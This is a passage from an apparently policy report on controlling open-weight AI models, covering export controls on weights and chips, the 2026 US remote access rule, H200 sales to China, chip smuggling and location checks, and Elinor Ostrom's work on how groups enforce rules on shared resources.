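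It is unclear whether the courts would accept a licensing system for model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, notes that nobody knows whether weights count as speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless. The *Bernstein* panel's objections suggest that these protections would be clear criteria, a deadline for officials and a quick route to a judge. It helped Bernstein that programmers read source code to learn from one another. Nobody reads weights that way, though researchers do study them with software.

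Unpublished weights are easier to control in practice than either precedent. One person could write PGP or design a pistol, but a frontier model comes from a company that spends heavily on computing. The precedents are more discouraging once weights are published. The pistol files spread even though government action kept them off the original website.

### Before publication, and afterwards through hosts

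*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work against open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious is the decision to publish, because a single company makes it.

Developers sometimes let people use a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the full weights by 27 July. A government could use those 11 days to test the model before anyone could download it. It would have to decide whether to allow the release much faster than licensing offices usually do, or require developers to leave a longer gap.

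Once a model's weights are published, governments have to act through the companies that store and run the files. If a government banned a model, hosting sites would have to delete it and block new uploads, and cloud companies would have to stop offering it. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues for such bans. It argues that a government's safety reviews have no force unless the government can restrict the models that fail, and that an exemption for open models would leave out those that nobody can withdraw later.

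The American government was considering similar steps in 2026. Lawfare describes a move to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions were "on the table".

Such a ban would be easy to avoid. The Tech Policy Press essay quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread round the world within minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. A site can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but altering a single weight changes the fingerprint. Cloud companies generally cannot tell which model a customer is running on rented chips unless they inspect the customer's work.

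Peng's objection is strongest when one determined group could do the damage. A ban might still help against harms that depend on widespread, casual use, because most businesses would obey it and most people would not bother to look for another copy. It could also make very large models harder to use, since few people own enough hardware to run them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should drop export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and that the firms providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

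### Sovereignty and research

Many governments build on open weights because they do not want to depend on a foreign company. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclosed their method, 19 started from published weights and another four combined published weights with models built from scratch. Without open releases, more than half would have had to work differently. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a commentary from the American security think tank CNAS, also connects the future of open weights with AI sovereignty.

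The June letters made this worry more concrete. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, this would hurt both American AI companies and the economies that relied on them. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models. That is plausible, but Chinese models were already spreading quickly, so the shutdown's effect is hard to measure. If customers do switch to models that nobody can turn off, each shutdown will weaken the government's power to cut off access.

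Controls would also restrict research, because outside researchers need the weights to study how a model works or to test what happens when someone removes its safeguards. Even CAISI, which gets open models from Hugging Face to test them, would need an exemption from a hosting ban. An essay in Just Security argues that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and that export controls do little about domestic misuse.

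Technology companies have made a similar case. More than 230 companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in a letter against broad restrictions. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* says that open models let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on a single provider. Nvidia, which published the letter, has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells chips to people who run open models.

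### Which developers the controls reach

Closed laboratories are the most exposed to export controls. Their home governments can stop them from sending weights abroad and, if courts uphold the reasoning in the June letters, can also cut off their foreign users.

Export controls can stop an open-weight laboratory only before it publishes, and mainly when its own government imposes them. The US government cannot refuse Moonshot a licence to publish from Beijing, and a Chinese refusal would not bind Amazon. One country acting alone would gain some time. In Raschka's December count, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo trailed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days. If Ergo were the best open model left after a Chinese ban, the ban would have added 84 days to open models' lag behind the closed frontier.

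Export controls have little effect on developers scattered across many countries. Another Just Security essay argues that the controls are unlikely to succeed where innovation spreads through open releases and developer networks on every continent. A government can prosecute a contributor who lives in its territory, as American prosecutors considered doing with Zimmermann, but they could not prosecute the Europeans who scanned his code from a book.

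## Can controls on chips and rented computing reach developers who reject the rules?

Chip controls can reach a developer who rejects the rules, because a supplier can refuse a sale without the buyer's cooperation. The developer then has to train on fewer or worse chips. But American controls have not kept Chinese laboratories far behind the frontier. In their present form, the controls also give those laboratories no reason to follow a safety rule, because they deny the same chips to careful and reckless Chinese companies.

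### Why chips are easier to stop than files

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and a large training run needs thousands of them. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100 accelerators weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts. A cluster of 10,000 chips takes 1,250 of these servers, which weigh more than 160 tonnes in total and draw up to about 12.5 megawatts. A smuggler can hide a few servers, but a data centre of that size is harder to hide because it needs builders, a power company and a supply of spare parts.

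Chips also go out of date. A laboratory with a stockpile can train models on it for years but falls behind competitors that buy each new generation, so the controls take time to work.

### How American law follows a chip abroad

Many of Nvidia's chips never enter the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and another company may build them into servers for a data centre in Malaysia. American law still applies because of the foreign direct product rule, which treats some foreign-made goods as American for export purposes:

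1. The factory uses American software, or machines based on American technology, as practically every advanced chip factory does.
2. If the chip is also powerful enough to be on the American control list, it counts as a "direct product" of that technology.
3. Anyone who sends the chip to a restricted buyer or country then needs an American export licence, even if neither the sender nor the recipient is American.
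4. BIS can cut off a company that ignores this from American goods and technology.

American police cannot raid a warehouse in Malaysia, so the rule relies mainly on the last step, which is again outcasting. Outcasting works because most technology companies need something from the United States.

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data, and brought more foreign-made goods under American law, as Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. In January 2025 it told chip factories to check their customers more carefully. The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the older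 restrictions, including those on China, stayed in force, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

### Sales of the H200 to China

The United States still bans sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, but since January 2026 it has considered licences case by case for the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the licences required Chinese buyers to follow export-compliance procedures and an independent tester in the United States to examine the chips. They also limited shipments to China to half of those to American customers. The chips carried a 25 per cent tariff.

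In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them.

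By then many of the refusals came from the Chinese government. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the whole $2.4 billion had paid for those chips, each would have cost $4,000, and an H200 normally sells for several times that. Nvidia may not have booked all of them as sales, or the figure may be too high.

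A company could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in under a year with only 10,000 H200s if it used them for nothing else.

American vetting of the buyers also looks weak. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* describes a New York Times investigation of one approved buyer, New Matrix. Reporters found the building at its listed address empty, and corporate records linked its owners to an investment firm under American trade restrictions.

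### The remote access rule

A Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could still rent them in another country. BIS announced a rule against this on 15 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS collects comments, due by 19 January 2027. The rule also deleted the unenforced control on the weights of closed models.

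The rule binds companies that sell or ship advanced chips, and operators of data centres outside the United States, whatever their nationality. It applies when a data centre provides more than a set amount of computing to companies from Macau, or from China or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

BIS measures the computing in units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores 15,832, and the limit is 12 million. So the limit is

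12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758 chips

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes the same calculation for newer hardware and finds that 334 Nvidia B200 chips together exceed the limit.

The duties fall on sellers first and then on operators:

1. Before a sale, the seller must obtain the results of the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who owns or controls them.
2. If the seller knows that the data centre will exceed the limit, it needs an export licence. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, the law presumes that the seller knows.
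3. An operator that later begins to exceed the limit needs a licence too, even if it had no part in importing the chips.
4. An operator that was already providing such a service must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

BIS counts linked sites together. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

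Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a US licence, whatever the chips will be used for, unless the recipient is an American company. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security rule that sets this requirement, also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Trager and his colleagues proposed a similar penalty for states that kept trading with an excluded country, but here the United States is making the threat alone.

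The rule leaves two large gaps. A chip in an American data centre has not left the country, so the National Law Review concludes that the text does not cover Chinese companies that rent computing there. And 758 chips are enough for a fairly strong model. At the useful speed assumed earlier, they could match the estimated training computation of Kimi K2.5 in

5.8 × 10²⁴ / (758 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.9 × 10⁷ seconds, or about seven months

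A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take just over two years, so the limit is a much greater obstacle to the largest models.

### Doubts about legal authority

The June letters to Anthropic raised a similar doubt. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives has passed the bill, but it has not become law. The law firm WilmerHale therefore argues in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS may lack authority for parts of its rule.

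The duty on sellers looks safest legally. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia moves between countries, and BIS has often made licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. The duty on operators is more doubtful because the chips stay in place. BIS treats the change of customer as a "transfer" within the country.

BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already prohibited some of these arrangements, for example when a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. It advises companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past deployments "contestable".

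Operators may comply anyway, as Anthropic did in June, because a data centre that wants Nvidia's next chips has good reason not to fight.

### Counting smuggled chips

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips that reach China illegally. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into the country during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If one laboratory had the median number and used them efficiently, it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three weeks. In practice, smuggled chips go to many buyers, who use them for many things.

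Figures from criminal cases are firmer but smaller. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, which is about 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. Other cases remain unproven. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that serves Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

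### Checking where a chip is

A chip's location can be checked from a distance by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware, so that another machine cannot answer for it, and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the round trip takes 20 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 10 milliseconds going each way, and the chip is no farther away than

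200,000 × 0.010 = 2,000 km

If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. The owner can delay the chip's reply to the server, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster.

Real cables take detours and network equipment adds delay, so a chip is usually much closer to the server than the calculated limit. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. In *Constraint-Based Geolocation of Internet Hosts* (2006), Gueye and colleagues tested this method on ordinary internet computers and found a median error of under 25 kilometres in western Europe and under 100 kilometres in the United States. That would be accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but the owners of those computers were not trying to disguise their locations.

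Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location partly from such delays. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips. In mid-November 2026, Tang still listed chip tracking among the proposals senators were pursuing.

Location checks would help most against smuggling. A chip that fails to reply might be broken or switched off rather than moved, but a thousand missing replies from one buyer would justify an inspection. The checks cannot show who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia used all day by a laboratory in Beijing would pass, which is why the remote access rule relies on customer records.

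### Less computing, but a short lag

The controls seem to have limited the size of Chinese training runs. As of October 2026, the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk reports. Epoch speculatively estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released 15 months earlier, used 25 times as much.

Yet the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only about half a year behind the best closed models. Chinese laboratories evidently get more capability from each computing operation. One way is to activate only a fraction of a model's parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B to about a twenty-fifth of what using all its parameters would require. Developers can also learn from published research and train on the answers of stronger models.

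More efficient training weakens the case for chip controls but doesn't defeat it. American laboratories can adopt the same efficiencies and apply them to more chips. Laboratories also need computing for experiments and for serving customers, which the figure for a final training run doesn't include. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Without the controls, Chinese laboratories might have caught up entirely. The controls have probably delayed them by some months, but any precise figure would be a guess because nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls.

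### Slowing a rival without changing its conduct

A penalty encourages good behaviour only if good behaviour avoids it. The earlier condition for a rule to hold, *pL* > *g*, assumed that a developer who complied would keep its benefits. Suppose instead that it loses them with probability *q* even when it complies. Breaking the rule then adds only *p* − *q* to its risk, and the rule holds only if

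(*p* − *q*)*L* > *g*

In the earlier example, *L* was 16 and *g* was 10. If the others exclude nine in ten breakers and one in ten compliant developers, the left side is 0.8 × 16 = 12.8, which is more than 10, so the rule holds. If they exclude nine in ten of both, the left side is zero however harsh the exclusion is, because both groups are equally likely to face it.

American chip controls are close to the second case. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes their aim as limiting China's access to chips that are "critical for military advantage", and the rules mostly depend on where a company has its headquarters. None of the published conditions for H200 sales concerned how the buyer tests its models or whether it publishes the weights. As a Chinese company, Moonshot would probably face the same controls even if it cancelled its next open release.

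Chip controls could support a safety rule if chips went only to compliant laboratories. BIS already reviews many applications case by case, so it could in principle attach safety conditions to export licences. For this to work, laboratories would have to believe that the chips would keep coming, but H200 sales began and ended within a year. Beijing would also have to let the chips in.

Slowing a rival can still help safety, because it gives everyone else longer to prepare for what the rival will release. But a chip shortage may encourage open releases, because a laboratory without enough chips to serve foreign customers can publish its weights and let users supply their own hardware. ChinaTalk says openness has won Chinese companies trust and worldwide adoption but cost them revenue. It is unclear how much the chip shortage contributed to that openness.

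### Will China make its own?

Critics argue that the controls speed up Chinese chip-making. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market when the first H200s arrived. If that continues, the threat to withhold American chips will weaken, because Chinese buyers will need them less.

China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy worse products from domestic suppliers. The US government has tried to limit this effect by restricting the equipment and memory that those suppliers need. For now, many Chinese companies still want more computing than they can get at home. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote access rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according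 to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Laboratories that need chips will respond differently to a threat to cut off supply than a government that refuses imports.

Nvidia doesn't expect the rule to reduce its total revenue, because other customers are waiting for its chips. This exclusion is therefore unusually cheap for Nvidia to carry out, at least while demand exceeds supply. It may harm the United States more, since China's commerce ministry has promised unspecified countermeasures.

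### Developers within reach

Export controls do not limit which chips a closed American laboratory can use at home. If Anthropic or OpenAI rejected a safety rule, the US government would need domestic law to cut off the company's computing. A closed laboratory abroad is more vulnerable to export controls, especially in a country without its own chip industry, because it needs hardware both to train its next model and to serve customers.

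An open-weight laboratory such as Moonshot needs chips to train its models, so withholding them can delay its next model or make it smaller. This does not affect models the laboratory has already published, and it would influence a decision to publish only if the laboratory could keep its chip supply by not releasing its weights.

These controls mostly can't reach the scattered group. The decentralised training run for INTELLECT-1 used at most 112 chips at once, about 15 per cent of the remote access limit. Running a copy of Kimi K3 takes about 16 H200s, or 2 per cent of the limit. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, and a group of volunteers may not have a headquarters.

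## When do groups enforce rules on themselves?

Groups can enforce rules on themselves when their members depend on something they share, can easily watch one another and expect to remain neighbours. Farmers, herders and fishers have done this for centuries, often without an official policing them day to day. Most of the evidence concerns common-pool resources such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. These are hard to fence off, and whatever one person takes is no longer available to others.

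### Hardin's claim and Ostrom's reply

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) that people who share a resource will ruin it. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture keeps the whole profit but bears only a small part of the damage, so every herder adds cows until the grass is gone. Hardin saw private property as the remedy for land, but recognised that nobody can easily fence air or water. For those he wanted rules backed by force, or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" (quoted in CEI's *The Tragedy of the Commons Revisited*). His later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, describes a fenced area of 390 square miles in northern Africa that still had plenty of grass in 1974. Its owners moved their animals to a new section each year, while outside the fence grazing had stripped the ground.

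Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, replied that neither the state nor the market reliably protects natural resources, and that some communities have managed them well with neither in charge. Hardin's pasture is open to everyone, but a village common usually has owners who keep strangers out and limit how much each owner takes.

In 1517, the Swiss village of Törbel ruled that no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official enforced the limit and kept half of any fine. Counting was easy because all the cows went up the mountain together, and the village needed the number anyway to divide the summer's cheese. Törbel's families also owned private fields and gardens, so they knew about private property and chose common ownership for the pastures. The land stayed productive for centuries. In a sense, the villagers had the mutually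 agreed coercion that Hardin asked for, but they did not need a state to run it.

### Eight principles and the canals of Valencia

Ostrom compared arrangements that had lasted and found that their rules differed a great deal, but that they shared eight general features, which she called design principles. The irrigation canals around Valencia, in eastern Spain, show how the principles work. In May 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to approve written rules, some of which were already old customs.

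| Principle | In Valencia |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Water rights belong to land that farmers irrigated before the Christian reconquest of 1238 |
| 2. The rules suit local conditions, and people contribute in proportion to what they take | Farmers take water in turn, and those who receive the most pay the highest fees |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | Farmers meet to revise the rules and elect officials |
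| 4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to them | Guards patrol the canals and answer to an elected farmer |
| 5. Penalties start small and grow with repetition or gravity | Fines are low for a farmer who usually keeps the rules |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | A water court meets every Thursday outside the cathedral, without lawyers |
| 7. Governments let users make their own rules | The canal communities have had considerable freedom to govern themselves |
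| 8. In larger systems, small units belong to bigger ones | Seven canals run their own affairs, and their heads meet to decide on shared problems |

In an ordinary dry season, water passes from farm to farm along the canal in a fixed order. When it reaches a farmer, he opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, as long as he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round. In a severe drought, officials make more of the decisions and give priority to the crops that need water most.

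Records from Castellón, which ran its canals in a similar way, show how well farmers obeyed. Guards and farmers brought 441 cases that ended in fines in 1443, and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, and the books record about 200 such offences a year. The recorded rate is therefore

200 / (1,000 × 25) = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

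The guards surely missed some thefts. Even if they missed three out of four, farmers took water illegally only about 3 per cent of the times they had the chance. The estimate is rough, because nobody knows exactly how many farmers there were or how often each was tempted.

Fines for stealing water in Castellón were usually a few pennies, while the stolen water could save a season's crop. The earlier condition for enforcement, *pL* > *g*, could therefore hold there only if *L* included much more than the fine, such as a farmer's reputation among people he would live beside all his life.

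### Why would anyone punish a neighbour?

Catching a water thief helps every farmer on the canal, but the farmer who reports him loses time and may make an enemy, so each would rather leave the job to somebody else. Social scientists call this the second-order problem, because a group that penalizes free riding must also keep its members from free riding on the work of punishment.

Suppose that reporting a thief brings the group a benefit *B*, which its *n* members share equally, and costs the person who does it *c*. A purely selfish member reports the thief only if

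*B*/*n* > *c*

With *B* = 100, *n* = 50 and *c* = 5, his share is 2, which is less than *c*, so he keeps quiet even though the group would gain 95 if he spoke up. A private reward *r* changes the condition to *B*/*n* + *r* > *c*, so here any reward above 3 is enough for him to speak up.

The villages Ostrom studied influenced both *c* and *r*. In Valencia, the next farmer in line waits at his gate for water, so he notices without extra effort if his neighbour takes too long. In Castellón, the accuser received a third of the fine. Japanese villages let the guards of their common forests keep the sake that offenders handed over as a penalty. Rewards like these could tempt a guard to invent offences, but guards answered to the users and could lose their jobs.

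A farmer who checks on his neighbours along a canal also gains something when he catches nobody, because he learns that he can safely keep the rules himself. Similarly, most people pay their taxes willingly if they believe that others pay too and know that somebody will force the cheats to pay. The political scientist Margaret Levi calls this kind of obedience "quasi-voluntary".

This also helps explain why low fines can work. A small fine stops the theft, shows everyone that thieves get caught and reminds the offender of the rule. A ruinous fine for one theft in a desperate week might turn a generally honest farmer against the system. If he keeps stealing, the others can raise the penalty, in some places as far as banishment.

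### Promises and fines in the laboratory

Villages differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a fine, so Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) ran experiments in which people shared an artificial resource. The title of their paper, *Covenants with and without a Sword*, refers to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's claim that promises without a sword behind them are only words.

Eight players each received tokens in every round and privately divided them between two uses. A token in the safe use always earned 5 cents. Tokens in the shared pool earned more at first, but the return on each one fell as the group put in more. If the group put *X* tokens into the pool, its total gain over the safe use, in cents, was

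18*X* − 0.25*X*²

The group gains the most, 324 cents, when *X* is 36, or 4.5 tokens each. But if one player then adds a token, he gains almost 8 cents and the other seven together lose slightly more than that. Selfish players keep adding tokens until each has put in 8. *X* is then 64 and the group gains 128 cents, about 40 per cent of the maximum. Above 72 tokens, the group does worse than if nobody had put any in.

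Some groups had 10 tokens per player and others had 25, which let them do far more damage. Without any discussion or fines, the 10-token groups reached 37 per cent of the maximum, according to Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, and the 25-token groups ended slightly below zero. She reports these results for groups with 25 tokens per player:

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum yield |
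|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine one another | −3% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 39%, but the costs of punishment wiped out the gain |
| Talk face to face before each round, without fines | 62% |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85%, or 69% after the costs of punishment |
| Choose a joint plan and their own fines | 93% in groups that did so, 56% in groups that declined |

In the first fining experiments, a player paid between 5 and 20 cents to take between 10 and 80 cents from someone else. Players paid often, especially when fining was cheap, and mostly fined those who had overused the pool. A selfish player would never pay, because the benefit goes mostly to others. The results therefore suggest that the formula for the second-order problem underestimates how willing people are to fine others, since anger can partly substitute for a reward. Some players who had been fined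 also took revenge by fining people who had shown restraint, because they suspected those people of having fined them.

Talking worked surprisingly well, even though nobody could enforce the players' promises. In the 10-token groups, it raised the yield to nearly 100 per cent. Players could see the group's total but not who had cheated, so they scolded the unknown culprit, and that was often enough to curb the cheating. In the 25-token groups, where cheating paid more, players broke their agreements 13 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent in the 10-token groups.

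The 93 per cent result needs more caution. Only six groups could choose their own fines, and four did. Those four may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the fines may not explain all of their success. All the players had also taken part in earlier experiments.

Later work casts more doubt on fines than on agreements. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, note that punishment by fellow players had raised cooperation in simpler experiments, where each contribution brought the same return. In their experiment, returns varied as they do in a real fishery, and punishment raised neither cooperation nor yield, whether or not the players could also make agreements. Agreements worked much better. On this evidence, fines may help protect an agreement, but they are a poor substitute for one.

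### Failures, and a review of 91 studies

Ostrom also studied communities that failed. In Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka, people took turns to cast large nets from the beach. The rota shared the good and bad fishing times fairly, but the village could not keep out new nets. When fish prices rose, far more nets joined the rota than the beach could profitably support. Each owner waited longer for a turn, and most of the gain went into buying and crewing unnecessary nets. Officials had the power to limit the number of nets but did not use it effectively.

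Overgrazing was rare on Switzerland's alpine pastures, but it occurred where several villages shared a pasture without a common set of rules. Each village might have governed its own herders well, but the villages still needed a shared limit on total grazing.

Ostrom chose her successes because they had lasted, so her list of eight principles might only describe the survivors. She called the list speculative and did not claim that a group needs all eight. In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás tested it against 91 studies published after her book. They found that the evidence supported the principles well overall, but suggested splitting three of them because each combined two ideas. For example, a group may know who its members are without knowing where its forest ends. Rules can suit local conditions and still divide the work unfairly, and users can watch each other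 closely while nobody checks the fish stock. Some researchers thought sharp boundaries were too rigid for places where people such as travelling herders need to share land flexibly.

The review could not show what would happen if a random community adopted the principles. Its studies came from academic databases, a special library at Ostrom's own research centre and the citations between papers. Surviving institutions are also easier to study than ones that collapsed and left no records, so successes may be overrepresented. Several principles often appear together, so their effects are hard to separate. It is also unclear whether good monitoring keeps a group together or whether people who already trust each other find monitoring easier.

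### What the state contributed

Ostrom's seventh principle requires governments to accept local rules, although people often read her as saying that communities can manage without the state. If a government thinks that only it may regulate a fishery, anyone who dislikes the fishers' rules can ask officials to overturn them. In Valencia and Törbel, no outside authority did the daily policing, but both communities worked within larger legal systems that accepted their right to govern themselves.

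Some of Ostrom's cases relied much more directly on public institutions. In the first half of the twentieth century, cities, companies and farmers were emptying the groundwater basins beneath Los Angeles. State law encouraged them to race to pump, because a user who cut back could lose water, and perhaps legal rights, to others who kept pumping. If the water level near the coast fell too far, seawater could permanently ruin a basin. The users of three basins eventually negotiated limits on pumping and turned to the courts to settle their rights and make the limits binding. They also had a lot to lose, since in 1985 imported water cost $240 per acre-foot (the amount that covers an acre one foot deep), compared with about $134 for pumping groundwater.

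The Los Angeles users wrote much of the agreement themselves, but the state could enforce it through a court if a user was reluctant to comply. This gave each user some assurance that the others could not simply keep pumping.

States have also destroyed local enforcement. In the 1950s and 1960s, many developing countries nationalised their forests and water. Villagers' rules lost their legal standing, but governments had too little money and too few staff to replace the villagers' monitoring. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom cites studies of the damage to forests in Thailand, Nepal and India, and a comparison of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal. Farmers' canals of mud, timber and stone supported higher yields than concrete systems run by national agencies. Farmers may have organised themselves where conditions were already better, so their management may not explain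 the whole difference, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that an official regulator always does better.

### Governing from many centres

One village meeting can't govern a whole river or city, and a single central office may know little about local conditions. In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described an alternative, a "polycentric" system with many centres of decision that are formally independent of one another. They argued that the patchwork of local governments in American cities, which reformers at the time thought chaotic, could work as a coherent system if its parts competed, made contracts with one another or used shared institutions to settle their disputes. One would have to study a particular city to find out whether its governments did so.

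*Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom 2009) describes a study of 80 metropolitan areas in which Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues rarely found two police forces doing the same job for the same people. The most efficient arrangement combined many forces for direct services, such as patrols, with a few large providers of radio communications and crime laboratories. Small forces knew their streets, and expensive equipment was cheaper to share. This is good evidence against merging every police force into one, but weaker evidence on how to make an unwilling party obey, because American police forces already work under state and federal law.

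She later applied the idea to climate change in a 2009 World Bank paper, *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change*, arguing that nobody should wait for a perfect global treaty. Cities, companies and households can cut emissions now, and many of them benefit directly, for example through cleaner air or lower energy bills. Others can also learn what works from their different policies.

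She acknowledged weaknesses in this approach. If one region limits emissions, factories may move to another. Local policies can conflict, projects can claim savings that nobody has properly checked, and people can change their behaviour to collect a subsidy. Those who do nothing still benefit from everyone else's efforts because, as Hardin had pointed out, nobody can fence the air.

Ostrom also warned against leaving everything to local groups. Some never organise, and in others a few powerful members write the rules for their own benefit. In her 1998 paper, she wanted larger bodies to settle conflicts between groups, supply scientific knowledge, monitor local systems and regulate global resources. Having many centres lets people try several solutions at once, but somebody still has to deal with harm that crosses between their territories.

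### When self-enforcement is likely

Groups are most likely to enforce rules on themselves when their members need the shared resource and expect to need it for a long time. A farmer who hopes to leave his land to his children has more to lose from a ruined irrigation canal than one who plans to sell next year. The group must also be able to keep outsiders away, because members have little reason to leave fish that outsiders will catch.

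To enforce rules on themselves, the members of a group have to be able to detect cheating without too much effort or expense, and they have to agree on what counts as cheating. Agreement is easier if they help write the rules and have somewhere to take disputes. Similar interests also help. In Ostrom's long-lived cases, the users did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, a handbook chapter by Ostrom, describes two open puzzles: how much such differences matter, and how large a group can become before self-enforcement breaks down.

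How a group should enforce its rules also depends on how much harm one breach can do. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village took more from the common forest than the rules allowed. Witnesses kept quiet because they knew their neighbours were desperate and thought the forest would recover, and it did survive. In another village, Shiwa, a single farmer could have taken water that everyone else needed by breaking a dike during a severe drought. All the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency was over, because nobody trusted even the guards to resist. Small first penalties suit a resource that can survive a few offences while the group finds the offender and gets him to comply again, but if the first breach could do irreparable damage, the group has to prevent it.

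## Do Ostrom's conditions hold among developers of open models?

Some of Ostrom's conditions hold among the dozen or so companies that can train a leading model, but few hold among the far larger number of people who modify published models. Both groups also have less reason to police themselves than farmers who share an irrigation system, because a farmer who steals water takes it from the other farmers, while a developer who publishes a dangerous model mostly endangers people outside the group.

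### What do developers share?

Published weights are not a common-pool resource, because copying them uses nothing up. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, argues that they can still be a commons. Citing a 2007 book edited by Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom, he notes that somebody has to store, document and maintain shared knowledge, and that this labour is scarce. A set of test questions, for example, loses its value once developers have trained their models on it.

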